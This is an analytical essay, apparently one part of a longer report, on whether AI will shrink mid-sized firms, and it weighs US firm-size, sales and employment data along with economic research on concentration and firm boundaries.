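# AI and mid-sized firms: will the middle shrink, and what would that mean for oversight?

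## Mid-sized firms and the ways a middle can go missing

Some economists and business writers expect artificial intelligence to leave rich economies with a few giant firms, many tiny ones and little in between. They reason that AI favours companies that already have the most data, computing power and customers, and also lets one or two people do work that used to need a department, while a company of a few hundred people gets neither benefit in full. The management writer Appelo, in *Forget Downsizing, Try Widesizing*, describes a barbell, with the middle as "the dangerous place". The forecast matters for oversight because mid-sized firms buy from, sell to and compete with the largest ones, and regulators have to supervise whatever mix of firms exists. If the middle thins out, fewer outsiders may be able to learn what a powerful company does with AI, judge it and make it change. Whether the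 middle will thin out and whether oversight would then suffer are separate questions.

Surowiecki (2025), writing in the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that the number of US companies with 250 to 499 employees has fallen by 22.5% since 2020, a figure he credits to Doug Tatum of Florida State University. He added that companies with 100 to 499 employees now make up fewer than 1% of US firms. *How solopreneurs will use AI to rival mid-sized companies* (2026) repeats the 22.5% and gives AI as the cause. That is a lot to conclude from a figure that covers only the upper part of the middle, starts from a pandemic year, and counts firms, whose number can fall while their jobs or sales hold up. The "fewer than 1%" is weaker still as a sign of trouble, because mid-sized firms are a small share of all firms in good times and bad.

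### What counts as mid-sized

There is no agreed definition of a mid-sized firm. Here it means one with 100 to 499 employees, unless another band appears beside the figure. US official statistics often don't show this group separately. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the small-business advocate inside the US government, counts every firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, including all those in this band. The European Union classes firms with up to 9 employees as micro, 10 to 49 as small and 50 to 249 as medium, so a firm with 300 employees is small by the SBA's definition and large by the EU's.

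A third convention defines mid-sized firms by revenue instead of headcount. The National Center for the Middle Market's *5 reasons why you need to know the mighty middle market* sets the range at $10 million to $1 billion a year and counts about 200,000 such companies in the United States, with a third of private-sector jobs. It also puts them at 3% of US companies, but 200,000 is only about 0.6% of the nearly 31.7 million small businesses it counts. The 3% is correct if businesses with no employees are left out, which is probably how it was calculated. Elsewhere the Center gives an average staff of 1,098. That can't be the average of all 200,000 firms, since it would imply some 220 million workers, more than the entire US labour force. A third of private-sector jobs spread over 200,000 firms comes to a little over 200 each, which is within the 100-to-499 headcount band. The revenue and headcount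 bands therefore overlap a good deal, but their figures are not interchangeable.

The apparent size of the middle depends as much on whether one measures firms, jobs, output or payroll as on the size band chosen. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, firms with fewer than 500 employees account for 99.9% of all US firms, 45.9% of private-sector jobs, 43.5% of GDP and 38.7% of private payroll. Most of these firms (82.3%) have no employees. The Census Bureau counted 29.8 million businesses without employees in 2022, with combined receipts of $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each. A boom in one-person businesses lowers the mid-sized share of firms even if no mid-sized firm closes.

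### Why the middle is always a small share of the count

There are very many small firms and very few large ones, and the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) cites Robert Axtell's finding that US firm sizes follow a Zipf-like pattern. In the simplest form of this pattern, the share of firms with at least *x* workers is 1/*x*, so one firm in ten has at least ten workers, one in a hundred has at least a hundred, and one in five hundred has at least five hundred.

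The share of firms in the 100-to-499 band is then 1/100 minus 1/500, or 0.8%. For the EU's medium class it is 1/50 minus 1/250, or 1.6%. Real data come close. *Efficiency through Evolution, A Darwinian Approach to Agent-Based Economic Forecast Modeling* (2025) compares a simulated economy with actual business records and finds about 87.6% micro firms, 10.8% small and 1.6% medium in both.

The same rule explains why jobs are distributed so differently from firms. Under it, there are ten times as many firms with 10 to 49 workers as with 100 to 499, but the larger firms each employ about ten times as many people, so the two groups have roughly equal numbers of jobs. A group that makes up under 1% of firms can therefore account for a large share of jobs.

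### The dispute over the "missing middle"

Development economists have argued for decades about a "missing middle" in poor countries. In their account, small producers stay small to avoid taxes and regulation or because they can't get credit, a few very productive firms grow large anyway, and mid-sized firms are rare.

Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, tested whether mid-sized firms are missing, using data on all manufacturing in India, Indonesia and Mexico, including the informal workshops that most surveys skip. If mid-sized firms were missing, a chart of firms by size should have two humps with a dip between them. They drew the chart in steps of ten workers, then redrew it for narrower ranges so that the many tiny firms would not hide the rest. Every version sloped smoothly downwards. Mid-sized firms were scarcer than in the United States, but so were large ones.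 They found no substantial bunching of firms just below the size thresholds in tax and labour law. They also found that output per worker and per unit of capital rises with firm size, which counts against the idea that small firms have high returns and are held back only by a lack of credit.

Hsieh and Olken traced the belief in a missing middle to a table in a survey article that the economist James Tybout published in 2000. The table gave shares of employment, not shares of firms, and for most countries it used only three size classes: under 10 workers, 10 to 49, and 50 or more. In Hsieh and Olken's own Indonesian data for 2006, the dip in the middle reappeared only when they both measured shares of employment and used these three classes. The smallest class then had 54% of jobs, the middle 12% and the largest 34%.

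A small invented economy with 10,000 jobs shows how this happens.

| Workers per firm | Number of firms | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

Both columns fall at every step, so there is one hump, at the bottom. When the jobs are sorted into the three classes from the old table, firms with under 10 workers have 50% of jobs, those with 10 to 49 have 12%, and those with 50 or more have 38%, which makes two humps with a dip between them. If the middle class runs from 10 to 199 workers instead, the shares become 50%, 31% and 19%, and there is one hump again. The firms are the same in both cases, and the dip appeared because the old classes combined five rows of the table in the open-ended top class and left the middle class with a single row.

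Tybout (2014), in *The Missing Middle, Revisited*, replied that two humps were the wrong thing to look for. The pressures that hold firms back vary from place to place, change over time and bite unevenly, so they would thin the middle without leaving a clean gap. He proposed comparing the actual share of mid-sized firms with the share they would have in an undistorted economy. For that benchmark he took the Pareto distribution, the general form of the 1/*x* rule, in which the share of plants with at least *x* workers is *x* to the power −*k*. A larger *k* means a country of smaller plants. When *k* is above 1, the share of jobs in plants with between *a* and *b* workers is

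*a*^(1−*k*) − *b*^(1−*k*).

Tybout chose the *k* that best fitted each country, then compared actual employment shares with the resulting curve. In Indonesia, plants with 10 to 49 workers had a share of manufacturing employment about 8.5 percentage points below the curve. The shortfall was 8.4 points in India in 2011 and 3 points in Mexico, but in the United States the same size class was 13.4 points above the curve. He then redefined the middle as 50 to 200 workers, using Asian data from another source. India's shortfall shrank to 2.9 points, while the middle in China, also a low-income country at that time, exceeded the benchmark by 15.4 points.

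Tybout ran his test on Hsieh and Olken's own employment shares, so the two sides disagree mainly about what "missing" means. Tybout seems to have the stronger case, because a middle can be thinner than it should be without a visible dip. But his result depends on the Pareto curve he uses as a benchmark, and he concedes that this assumption is restrictive. Later findings from Africa also depend on the definition. Tsaedu, Chen and Azmete (2023), in *Firm Size Distribution in African Manufacturing Firms*, found no second hump among all Ethiopian manufacturers. They did find a missing middle in employment shares by Tybout's method, and when they counted firms, they found large firms missing as well. Researchers writing for the World Bank about four sub-Saharan economies, who call the missing middle "an elusive concept", found that the middle's share of jobs stayed low when they changed the size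 cut-offs. The main reason was informal firms that never grow, and the size distribution of formal firms alone looked much like that in rich countries.

### Three tests

There are three tests for a hollow middle. The *two-humps test* checks for a dip between small and large firms at one point in time. The *falling-share test* tracks how a fixed band of firm sizes changes in its share of a chosen measure, such as jobs or sales. The *shortfall test* compares the actual share with a benchmark for what it should be.

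For AI the falling-share test is the natural one, and it does most of the work from here on. The forecast is about change, and a snapshot can't show change. The shortfall test has a further problem in rich countries. On Tybout's figures, US plants with 50 to 200 workers had 26.8 points more of manufacturing employment than the curve predicts. With the curve held still, that class could lose a quarter of all American manufacturing jobs and the test would still find nothing missing. (His figures are also for plants, and a giant company can own dozens of mid-sized plants. For firms one needs tables like the Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry*, which cover jobs, payroll and receipts by the size of the whole enterprise.)

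The falling-share test also has weaknesses. A firm that grows from 490 to 510 employees leaves the mid-sized band, so the middle's share can fall because firms succeed. Nor does a falling share by itself show hollowing out, which requires the shares of both the largest and the smallest firms to rise. If the largest firms gain share from all the others, that is ordinary concentration, which has different causes and may need different remedies.

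### Coase and the boundary of the firm

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation for the size of firms. He asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone if firms work so well. His answer was that both ways of getting work done cost something. Buying from outside involves transaction costs, the expense of finding a supplier, agreeing a price, writing a contract and checking the result. Doing the work inside replaces the contract with a manager's instruction, but it adds coordination costs, because every extra task takes up managers' attention and sends information through more people. As the Swiss business school IMD (2026) restates the rule, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out through the market. Suppose a kitchen-equipment maker can buy repairs at 100 per job, all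 costs included, but its own team can do them for 70. It takes repairs in-house, then warehousing, then advertising. Each addition stretches its managers further, and the firm stops growing when the next task would cost as much inside as outside.

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, could lower the cost of coordinating work inside a firm or the cost of buying it from outside. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, models the first cost. In its worked example, a firm's best size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* measures how well its members coordinate. The best size is 6 at *c* = 0.75 and about 16 at 0.9, and at 1 there is no limit. Making each worker more skilled raises output but doesn't change the best size. Klein and Wieczorek, who run a company that builds software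 for AI agents, emphasize the second cost. They argue that if agents make it easier to find, connect with and check suppliers, firms in many fields should shrink. Coase's rule doesn't determine which effect will be larger. Nor does it predict a hollow middle by itself, since that would require some firms to grow while others shrink. Klein and Wieczorek think this could happen in trades where a few platforms gather the customers and small specialists do the work.

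### Eight people and three hundred agents

Coase's rule is about tasks, while statistical offices mostly count people. For most of the last century, headcount could roughly stand in for tasks. But a company with eight employees, 300 AI agents running at any time and $30 million in yearly sales is a micro firm by headcount and a middle-market firm by revenue. Imas and colleagues count both humans and running copies of AI models as members of a firm, which would give this company a size of 308 and also place it in the middle. Their count suits a theory, but statisticians would struggle to use it because a company can start a thousand copies in the morning and stop them by lunch. Sales can also overstate the company's size if it passes most of its $30 million on to the suppliers of its AI models and computing.

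The gap between large firms' share of sales and their share of employment is older than AI. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, assembled long-run data for ten advanced economies. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the top 1% of firms by sales had around 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s, in the countries with such data. Their share of employment stayed near half throughout, so employment data alone would not have shown most of that rise. The researchers think the most likely explanation is automation, because large firms can best afford its fixed costs and can then expand without hiring in proportion.

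AI may now be opening a similar gap lower down. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its earlier employment path. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further behind their own paths than non-adopters had, because of slower hiring rather than layoffs. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Some firms that would have grown past 100 employees may now stay below that size while their sales keep rising, so the middle could look healthy in sales data even though it seems to be missing in headcount data. The falling-share test should therefore be run on both jobs and sales. If the middle loses jobs but keeps its sales, mid-sized businesses still exist with fewer employees, whereas losing both means that customers have gone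 elsewhere.

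## What has happened to mid-sized firms since the 1960s

Firms with fewer than 500 employees had over half of all receipts in 1963 and 35.6% in 2017, according to *Unpacking the Declining Receipts Share of Small Firms* (Press, 2024), a study for the SBA Office of Advocacy. Receipts are what a firm takes in from its customers, and the study left out businesses with no employees. It used the economic census, which the government takes every five years and which provides the best long record of American sales by firm size.

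Press gives the 1963 share as 55.7% in his summary and 56.8% in his text. The 56.8% is probably right, because his 1963 shares for the larger size classes add up to the remaining 43.2%. His summary also lists Rhode Island among the three states where small firms gained share, but in his text they lost 13.3 points there, so the text is safer to rely on.

### A tilt, not a barbell

Small firms' sales grew throughout the period and roughly quadrupled after inflation, but the sales of firms with 500 or more employees grew almost tenfold. The table below gives the percentage change in each size class's share of receipts, so a class whose share halved would be listed as −50%.

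| Employees per firm | Change in share of receipts, 1963–2017 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −57% |
| 5 to 19 | −54% (since 1982) |
| 20 to 49 | −43% |
| 50 to 99 | −24% |
| 100 to 499 | flat |
| 500 to 999 | +23% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | +47% |
| 10,000 or more | +56% |

The larger the firms, the better they did throughout the table, whereas in a barbell both ends would gain and the middle would lose. Firms with 10,000 or more employees rose from 23.8% of receipts to 37.0%, while firms with one to four employees fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Mid-sized firms, those with 100 to 499 employees, held a level share, so the 21 percentage points that large firms gained must have come from firms with fewer than 100 employees.

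A level share over 54 years can still hide some slippage. Between 1992 and 2017 the number of firms with 100 to 499 employees rose by 41%, the fastest growth of any class below 500, and their average receipts rose by 33.5% after inflation. Multiplied together, that is a little under a doubling of the band's sales. Large firms grew in number by 55% and in average receipts by 56.3%, so their combined sales went up about 2.4 times. Over those 25 years, then, the middle gained on every smaller class and lost ground to the giants. (Some of the large firms' gain belongs to small firms that grew, since a net 7,195 firms crossed the 500-employee line in the same period.)

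The national total also combines industries with very different trends. From 2002 to 2017, the share of receipts going to firms with fewer than 500 employees fell by 8.9 percentage points in health care, 8.1 in retail and 7.3 in wholesale. It fell by only 0.7 in information, where these firms started with just 16%, and rose by 5.9 in mining. Press divided the economy into 795 narrow industries and found that small firms had gained share in 289 of them, which together had over a third of all revenue. He also found that industry explained about 45% of the variation across states and industries, while the state explained about 2%, so state policy seems to have mattered little.

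The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) puts small businesses' share of receipts at 35.0%, or $17.8 trillion, in 2022. The 2024 edition puts it at 38.9%, or $14.6 trillion. A change in which businesses were counted probably explains the apparent recovery and later slump when these figures are compared with Press's for 2017. The $14.6 trillion is about $1.3 trillion more than Press's 2017 total, which is roughly what businesses with no employees took in that year, so the office probably included them. If it did the same for 2022, the share of small firms with employees was nearer 32% than 35%. Either way, the long decline did not reverse.

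According to the Census Bureau's *About this Program*, these tables include receipts only for years ending in 2 and 7, and the 2022 tables came out in 2025. Official American figures on sales by firm size for a year when businesses used AI widely will therefore probably not appear until about 2030. Until then, the falling-share test has to rely mostly on jobs data.

### Many more tiny firms

Employment shares also shifted slowly before the pandemic. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Firm size and share of employment change, 1992–2009* (2012), each size class's average share of employment was stable throughout. In 2006, 90,560 firms with 100 to 499 employees employed 17.5 million people, or 14.6% of private-sector jobs, according to the Census table *Major Industries by NAICs Codes*. The share of jobs at all firms with fewer than 500 employees fell from 50.2% that year to 45.9% in 2022,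 a smaller loss than in sales.

Business applications then rose from an average of about 273,000 a month in 2016 to 2019 to about 431,000 a month from April 2020, according to Press. There were 15.4 million businesses with no employees in 1997. By 2023 there were 30.4 million, which took in nearly $1.8 trillion, according to the Census Bureau (2026). The number of firms with 1 to 499 employees also increased, from 5.53 million in 2022 to 5.58 million in 2023.

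The Chicago Fed's *Small Business Employment in the Pandemic Era and Beyond* (2025) reports that firms with one to four employees rose to more than 60% of all firms with staff, the highest level since the series began in 2000. But their share of employment has fallen over time, and their average size dropped from 2.15 employees in 1993 to 1.95 in 2024. Firms with fewer than ten employees accounted for about 19% of net job gains in the recovery from the pandemic recession, compared with about 5% after the 2007–2009 recession, but larger firms added far more jobs. The share of jobs at firms with 50 or more employees returned to about its 2019 level and then began rising again.

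The number of small firms has grown, but their share of jobs has not. Through early 2024 only the larger firms were gaining share, which does not amount to a hollowing out of the middle. However, the Chicago Fed's top size class starts at 50 employees and includes both a 200-person manufacturer and Walmart, so its growing share doesn't show that mid-sized firms were doing well.

Recent job growth at smaller firms looks weaker than the headline of the newest official figures suggests. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026), firms with fewer than 250 workers created 51% of net new jobs between the third quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2025. That period began just after the economy lost more than 15 million jobs in a single quarter, so much of the growth is recovery. Over the last nine quarters of the series, these firms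 added about 227,000 jobs, while larger firms added about 561,000. In the first three quarters of 2025 alone, they lost 294,000 jobs, while larger firms gained 36,000.

A single quarter's job figures can suggest that mid-sized firms are either declining or reviving. In the first quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted a gain of 88,000 jobs at firms with 1 to 49 employees, a loss of 22,000 at those with 50 to 249 and a gain of 267,000 at those with 250 or more. In the previous quarter, however, firms with 50 to 249 employees supplied 51% of the net gain, according to the Bureau's *Firm size percentage share of gross job gains and losses*.

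### Has a fifth of the upper middle disappeared?

Surowiecki reported that the number of companies with 250 to 499 employees has fallen 22.5% since 2020. The figure comes from Doug Tatum's research, but it is unclear which dataset he used. This matters because American agencies publish several counts by size, some of companies and some of single workplaces, and these counts don't rise and fall together.

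No published count of companies in exactly this band settles the matter, but several related figures make a fall of that size hard to believe. The payroll processor ADP estimates that workplaces with 250 to 499 staff had 11.67 million jobs in January 2020 and 11.95 million in May 2026, a rise of 2.4%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes this monthly series in its FRED database as *Nonfarm Private Employment in Medium Establishments with 250 to 499 Employees*.

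It is not credible that the number of workplaces in this size class fell by 22.5% while their jobs rose, because the average workplace would have had to grow by about a third. *Private industry by supersector and size of establishment*, a government table for 2004, lists 28,916 workplaces in the class with 9.88 million jobs, an average of 342 each. A third more would be about 450, so nearly all the remaining workplaces would have to be close to the class's upper limit of 499. The argument is weaker for companies, since a giant retailer can own hundreds of 300-person warehouses, and their jobs would keep the ADP figure up while independent firms of that size failed.

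Other counts also support this, but not decisively. *Small Businesses Keep Getting Smaller in Big Wave of Downsizing*, a post by the blogger Mish, uses figures from the government's Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the count rose by 4 in the 250-to-499-employee class and by 197 in the 100-to-249 class, while it fell by more than 2,300 in the 20-to-49 class. The post calls these firms, but the census counts workplaces, and one year of data can't rule out an earlier fall.

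Census counts of whole companies use broader size bands. Investment firm Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024) charts 88,023 firms with 100 to 499 employees in 2021, only 3% fewer than in 2006. The choice of year matters a great deal, because these counts sort firms by their staff in the second week of March, and March 2021 was still deep in the pandemic. Apollo's figures give 607,038 firms with 20 to 499 employees that year. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025) gives 654,501 for 2022, almost 8% more than in 2021 and also more than the 626,425 in 2006. Firms with 250 to 499 employees are a small share of that total, so their number could have collapsed without showing in it, but only while the size classes around them were recovering.

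A change of definition can also make the number of mid-sized firms appear to fall sharply. The accounting and consulting firm RSM says in *Redefining the American Middle Market for the Modern Era* that the middle market has "consolidated" from 200,000 businesses to 125,000. But its older count covered companies with $10 million to $1 billion in revenue, and its newer one covers those with $30 million to $10 billion. The change removed companies between $10 million and $30 million, which far outnumber the ones it added between $1 billion and $10 billion. Some consolidation may have happened as well, but the two counts can't show how much.

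Even if the 22.5% is correct, the timing makes AI a doubtful explanation. The ADP workplaces lost 8% of their jobs between January and September 2020 and had regained them by July 2022. Lockdowns, a labour shortage and a steep rise in interest rates all came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public, in November 2022. Even in the twelve months to August 2025, only 7.6% of businesses used AI, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. If the upper middle did shrink from 2020, most of its firms were not competing against AI when the shrinking began.

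Surowiecki's more modest claim, that the number of midsize companies has plateaued, holds up better. In ADP's data, employment at workplaces with 250 to 499 staff grew by 24% over the 2010s, but by only 0.6% from January 2023 to May 2026. According to HCAMag's *Small businesses are now outgrowing the giants. HR take note*, employment since the pre-pandemic peak has grown by 12.2% at workplaces with 1 to 19 staff and by 8.6% at those with 500 or more. Growth in the 250-to-499 class was 2.4%. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, spoke in April 2026 of "softness in the middle". This is the pattern the barbell forecast predicts, and the best evidence for it in current data. However, ADP's figures are for workplaces, and official figures by firm show the smallest companies losing share or shedding jobs. A company that splits one 400-person office into several small ones would help produce ADP's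 pattern without changing the number of mid-sized firms.

### How superstar firms take over an industry

The problems of mid-sized firms predate the current wave of AI. Govindarajan (2019), in *Midsize Companies Are Growing, But Struggling to Earn Profits*, defined medium-sized firms as those outside the top and bottom 30%. Their share of firms is therefore always 40%, but their performance can still worsen. In a later article, summarised by the Tuck School of Business, he reported that midsize companies had their slowest growth in the 2010s and that their finances steadily worsened despite low interest rates. He suggested that a winner-takes-all economy might be the reason.

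Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020) give the best-known account of such an economy in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They set out to explain why the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, had been falling in the United States and elsewhere. A superstar firm is a highly productive firm that takes a large and growing share of its industry's sales. They argue that some firms in every industry are much more productive than others, and that sales move towards these firms when customers become quicker to switch to the best offer, for example because of global trade or easy price comparison online, or when a new technology widens the leaders' advantage. In their account, the most productive firms pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, so the industry's labour share falls even if no firm treats its workers any differently.

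The last step rests on a short formula. In their model a firm's labour share is

α/*m* + *wF*/*Y*,

where α measures how much production depends on labour, *m* is the markup (price divided by the cost of producing one more unit), *wF* is the pay of overhead staff whom every firm needs whatever its size, and *Y* is the firm's value added, meaning its sales less what it buys from other firms. Take α as 0.6 and overhead pay as $2 million. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 and value added of $10 million has a labour share of 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. A superstar with a markup of 1.5 and value added of $1 billion has 0.4 + 0.002, or about 40%. Overhead weighs heavily on the ordinary firm and almost vanishes for the superstar.

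Suppose an industry has 100 such ordinary firms, with $1 billion of value added between them, and one superstar, also with $1 billion. The industry's labour share is 55%. If half the ordinary firms close and the superstar takes over their business, the industry's labour share falls to 47.5%, although each surviving firm's labour share is about the same as before.

Autor and colleagues tested this on US economic census records for 1982 to 2012, covering six broad sectors. Within each narrow industry they measured concentration, the share of sales held by the largest firms. The four largest firms' share rose on average from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing, from about 24% to 35% in finance and from about 15% to 30% in retail. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving between firms rather than from changes inside them,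 and the typical firm's labour share hardly changed. They found similar patterns in other rich countries.

This is good evidence that sales moved to the largest firms, but much weaker evidence about mid-sized firms, because the top four firms' share doesn't show which other firms' shares fell. Productivity generally rises with size, so one would expect the smallest firms to lose first and most, and Press's figures show this for roughly the same decades. For the same process to shrink the middle, it would have to reach firms that are already fairly productive.

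### A century of concentration

US corporate assets were also becoming more concentrated long before the digital economy. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses US tax statistics on corporations by size. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from about 47% to about 88%. Before the 1970s, concentration rose mainly in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards mainly in services, retail and wholesale. It rose most in industries that spent heavily on research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster.

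Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann found a similar rise across ten advanced economies, which suggests that the United States is not a special case. These countries have different competition laws, tax systems and unions, so they are unlikely to have all made the same policy mistake for decades. A common cause, such as technology that favours large firms, is a more likely explanation.

The top 1% of firms includes many mid-sized ones. The US had about 6.4 million firms with employees in 2022, so the top 1% by headcount would be about 64,000 firms. Only 21,041 firms had 500 or more employees, so about two-thirds of the top 1% would be mid-sized. Tax data rank corporations by assets or sales instead, but the top 1% can still include mid-sized firms. Its share can therefore rise while mid-sized firms prosper, and some of the rise may even be theirs. New tiny firms can also raise that share. If a million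 freelancers incorporate, the top 1% gains 10,000 firms and its share goes up, although nobody's business has changed. The top 0.1% is a better guide to giant firms, and its share of assets also rose a great deal.

### Why software favours size

Suppose a retailer spends $20 million on software that predicts how much stock each shop needs. With 10 shops the cost is $2 million per shop, and with 2,000 shops it is $10,000. The software doesn't wear out with use, and every shop can run it at once. A delivery lorry does wear out, and two shops that need one at the same hour need two lorries.

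Economists call assets like this software *intangibles*. They include designs, data, brands, patents and ways of organising work. *Capitalism without Capital* (Haskel and Westlake, 2017) describes four features that set them apart from physical assets. They are scalable, as in the example. Their costs are usually sunk, because a failed firm can sell its lorries but seldom its half-finished software. They spill over to rivals, who can copy an idea. They also have synergies, so a stock system is worth more to a firm that has good sales data and an efficient warehouse. Scale, sunk costs and synergies all favour firms that are already big, while spillovers help other firms.

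This gives a firm of 300 people another reason to struggle. It is complex enough to need such systems but has too few sales to spread the cost over. A firm of five can often do without them or use a cheap subscription.

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, looked for the effect in American industries. He separated proprietary software, which firms build for their own use, from software anyone can buy, which gives no firm an advantage. Industries that invested more in proprietary systems became more concentrated, the four largest firms gained the most, and by his estimates these systems account for most of the rise in concentration. He used an instrumental variable, a statistical method for isolating the part of IT investment that doesn't itself result from being large, and his estimates are only as reliable as that instrument. The evidence that proprietary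 systems increase concentration is convincing, but the estimate that they account for most of the rise is less so.

Industries that sell intangibles also fit the pattern. In the Census Bureau's 2022 economic census, the 50 largest firms in information, a sector that includes software, telecoms and publishing, had $1.3 trillion of the sector's $2.2 trillion in revenue, a larger share than the top 50 firms had in any other sector.

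AI could help or hurt mid-sized firms. A trained model is an extreme example of an asset that is expensive to create and cheap to reuse, which favors large firms, but a mid-sized firm can avoid the fixed cost by renting a model by the month. The outcome depends on whether the advantage comes from the model, which anybody can rent, or from the data and processes that a firm builds around it.

### Were regulators asleep?

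Some economists put more of the blame on policy. They argue that American firms grew large because the authorities approved too many mergers and because incumbents lobbied for rules that kept rivals out. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018), in *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets*, argue that European markets used to be more protected than American ones but now have lower concentration and lower excess profits, and they credit the EU's stricter and more independent competition authorities. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimate that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. Most of the rise came from firms that already had high markups, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed.

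Higher markups are consistent with both explanations. A superstar firm with lower costs can charge the market price and keep the difference, and a monopolist sheltered from competition can charge a high markup without any cost advantage. Output and prices distinguish the two explanations better. If firms gain share by being more productive, their industry should produce more without raising prices, whereas a monopolist's industry should produce less and charge more. Ganapati (2021), in *Growing Oligopolies, Prices, Output, and Productivity*, examined US industries from 1972 to 2012 and found that those with rising concentration had faster growth in output and productivity, and no unusual rise in prices. Together with the similar result from Kwon and colleagues, this favours the productivity explanation on average across industries. It doesn't show that any particular merger was harmless,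 or that a firm that won its position by being more productive won't later defend it unfairly.

European data help test the policy explanation. *Industry Concentration in Europe and North America*, an OECD study by Bajgar, Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2019), uses firm-level records from ten European countries. In the average industry, the largest 10% of firms increased their share of sales by 2 to 3 percentage points between 2001 and 2012. In a second dataset, which treats all companies under one owner as a single business, concentration rose in about three out of four industries in both Europe and North America between 2000 and 2014. The rise was not confined to digital industries.

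Concentration also rose in Europe, where enforcement was stricter. This is evidence against the view that weak American enforcement is the main cause of rising concentration, but it does not rule out a smaller role for enforcement. The European rise is of little use as evidence about Europe's own mid-sized firms, because a firm often needs only about ten workers to be in the top 10%. That group therefore includes the EU's medium-sized class and many small firms.

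*From Population Growth to Firm Demographics* (Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania, 2022) links the shift of jobs to large firms to slower growth in the labour force. When the labour force grows more slowly, the economy needs fewer new firms. With fewer start-ups, the average firm is older, and because older firms tend to be larger, more jobs end up in large firms. This mechanism, which doesn't depend on superstar firms or lax regulation, could have contributed to the long decline in small firms' share of jobs. It fits the years since 2020 less well, because new businesses multiplied but the smallest firms' share of jobs did not rise.

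### National giants and local rivals

Another dispute is about what concentration means for customers. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. It is 1 when one firm has the whole market and close to 0 when thousands of tiny firms compete. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent hardware shop, each shop has a tenth of the national market, so the national index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The index in each town is 1. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the trade, the national index rises to 0.5² + 10 × 0.05², or 0.275, but the index in each town falls to 0.5 because shoppers there now have two shops to choose from instead of one.

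Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, used a commercial database of business locations and report that national concentration rose while local concentration fell across much of the US economy between 1990 and 2014. When an industry's largest firm opened a site in a new area, concentration there fell and stayed lower. Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, found instead that local concentration in retail rose almost in parallel with national concentration. They used Census records of what each store sold, so a supermarket that sells toys counts as a competitor of a toy shop. Their evidence on retail is better because it covers all stores and tracks products rather than each store's industry label.

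Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, measured concentration by product rather than by place, using surveys of what American consumers bought between 1994 and 2019. Concentration in narrow product markets was high but falling, and it rose only when they grouped products into broad sectors. They think big firms have been entering one another's markets, as when a shampoo maker starts selling skin cream.

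National and sector-wide measures of concentration matter more for the fate of mid-sized firms than the local and narrow measures that shoppers should care about most. A regional chain with 300 employees can lose half its trade when a competitor opens in every town it serves. Its customers then have a second shop to choose from, but that shop may well belong to a company with 100,000 employees.

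## How AI changes the cost of running a large organisation

Large firms have gained ground for decades even though they are hard to run. A company with 100,000 employees pays for layers of managers, for meetings, and for work that two departments duplicate because neither knows the other is doing it. It can still beat a rival with 300 employees if its software, brand and buying power save more than the bureaucracy costs. If AI made the bureaucracy cheaper, the largest firms would keep these advantages while their main handicap shrank.

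### Why firms stop growing

Coase's account depends on organising work becoming more expensive as a firm grows. Later economists attributed this rising cost to managers' limited attention, the loss of information between layers of management, and employees pursuing their own aims.

Robert Lucas's 1978 theory explains firm sizes by the limits of managers' attention. Some people manage better than others, but every extra worker spreads a manager's talent thinner, so the best managers run the largest firms, and even those firms can grow only so large. In 2000, Luis Garicano showed how a hierarchy saves managers' attention by having workers handle routine problems and pass up only those they can't solve.

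In 1967 Oliver Williamson assumed that each layer of a firm carries out only part of what the layer above intended, so less of what the top intends gets done as a firm adds layers. If that part is 90% and each boss has six subordinates, a firm with three layers below the top has 216 workers at the bottom, who carry out 73% of what the top intended. With six layers, it has 46,656 workers at the bottom, who carry out 53%.

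Private aims make coordination harder as a team grows. Slacking is easier to hide in a team of twenty than in a team of two, and subteams start to defend their own budgets. The number of pairs who might need to talk also rises from 1 to 190.

### Skill and coordination

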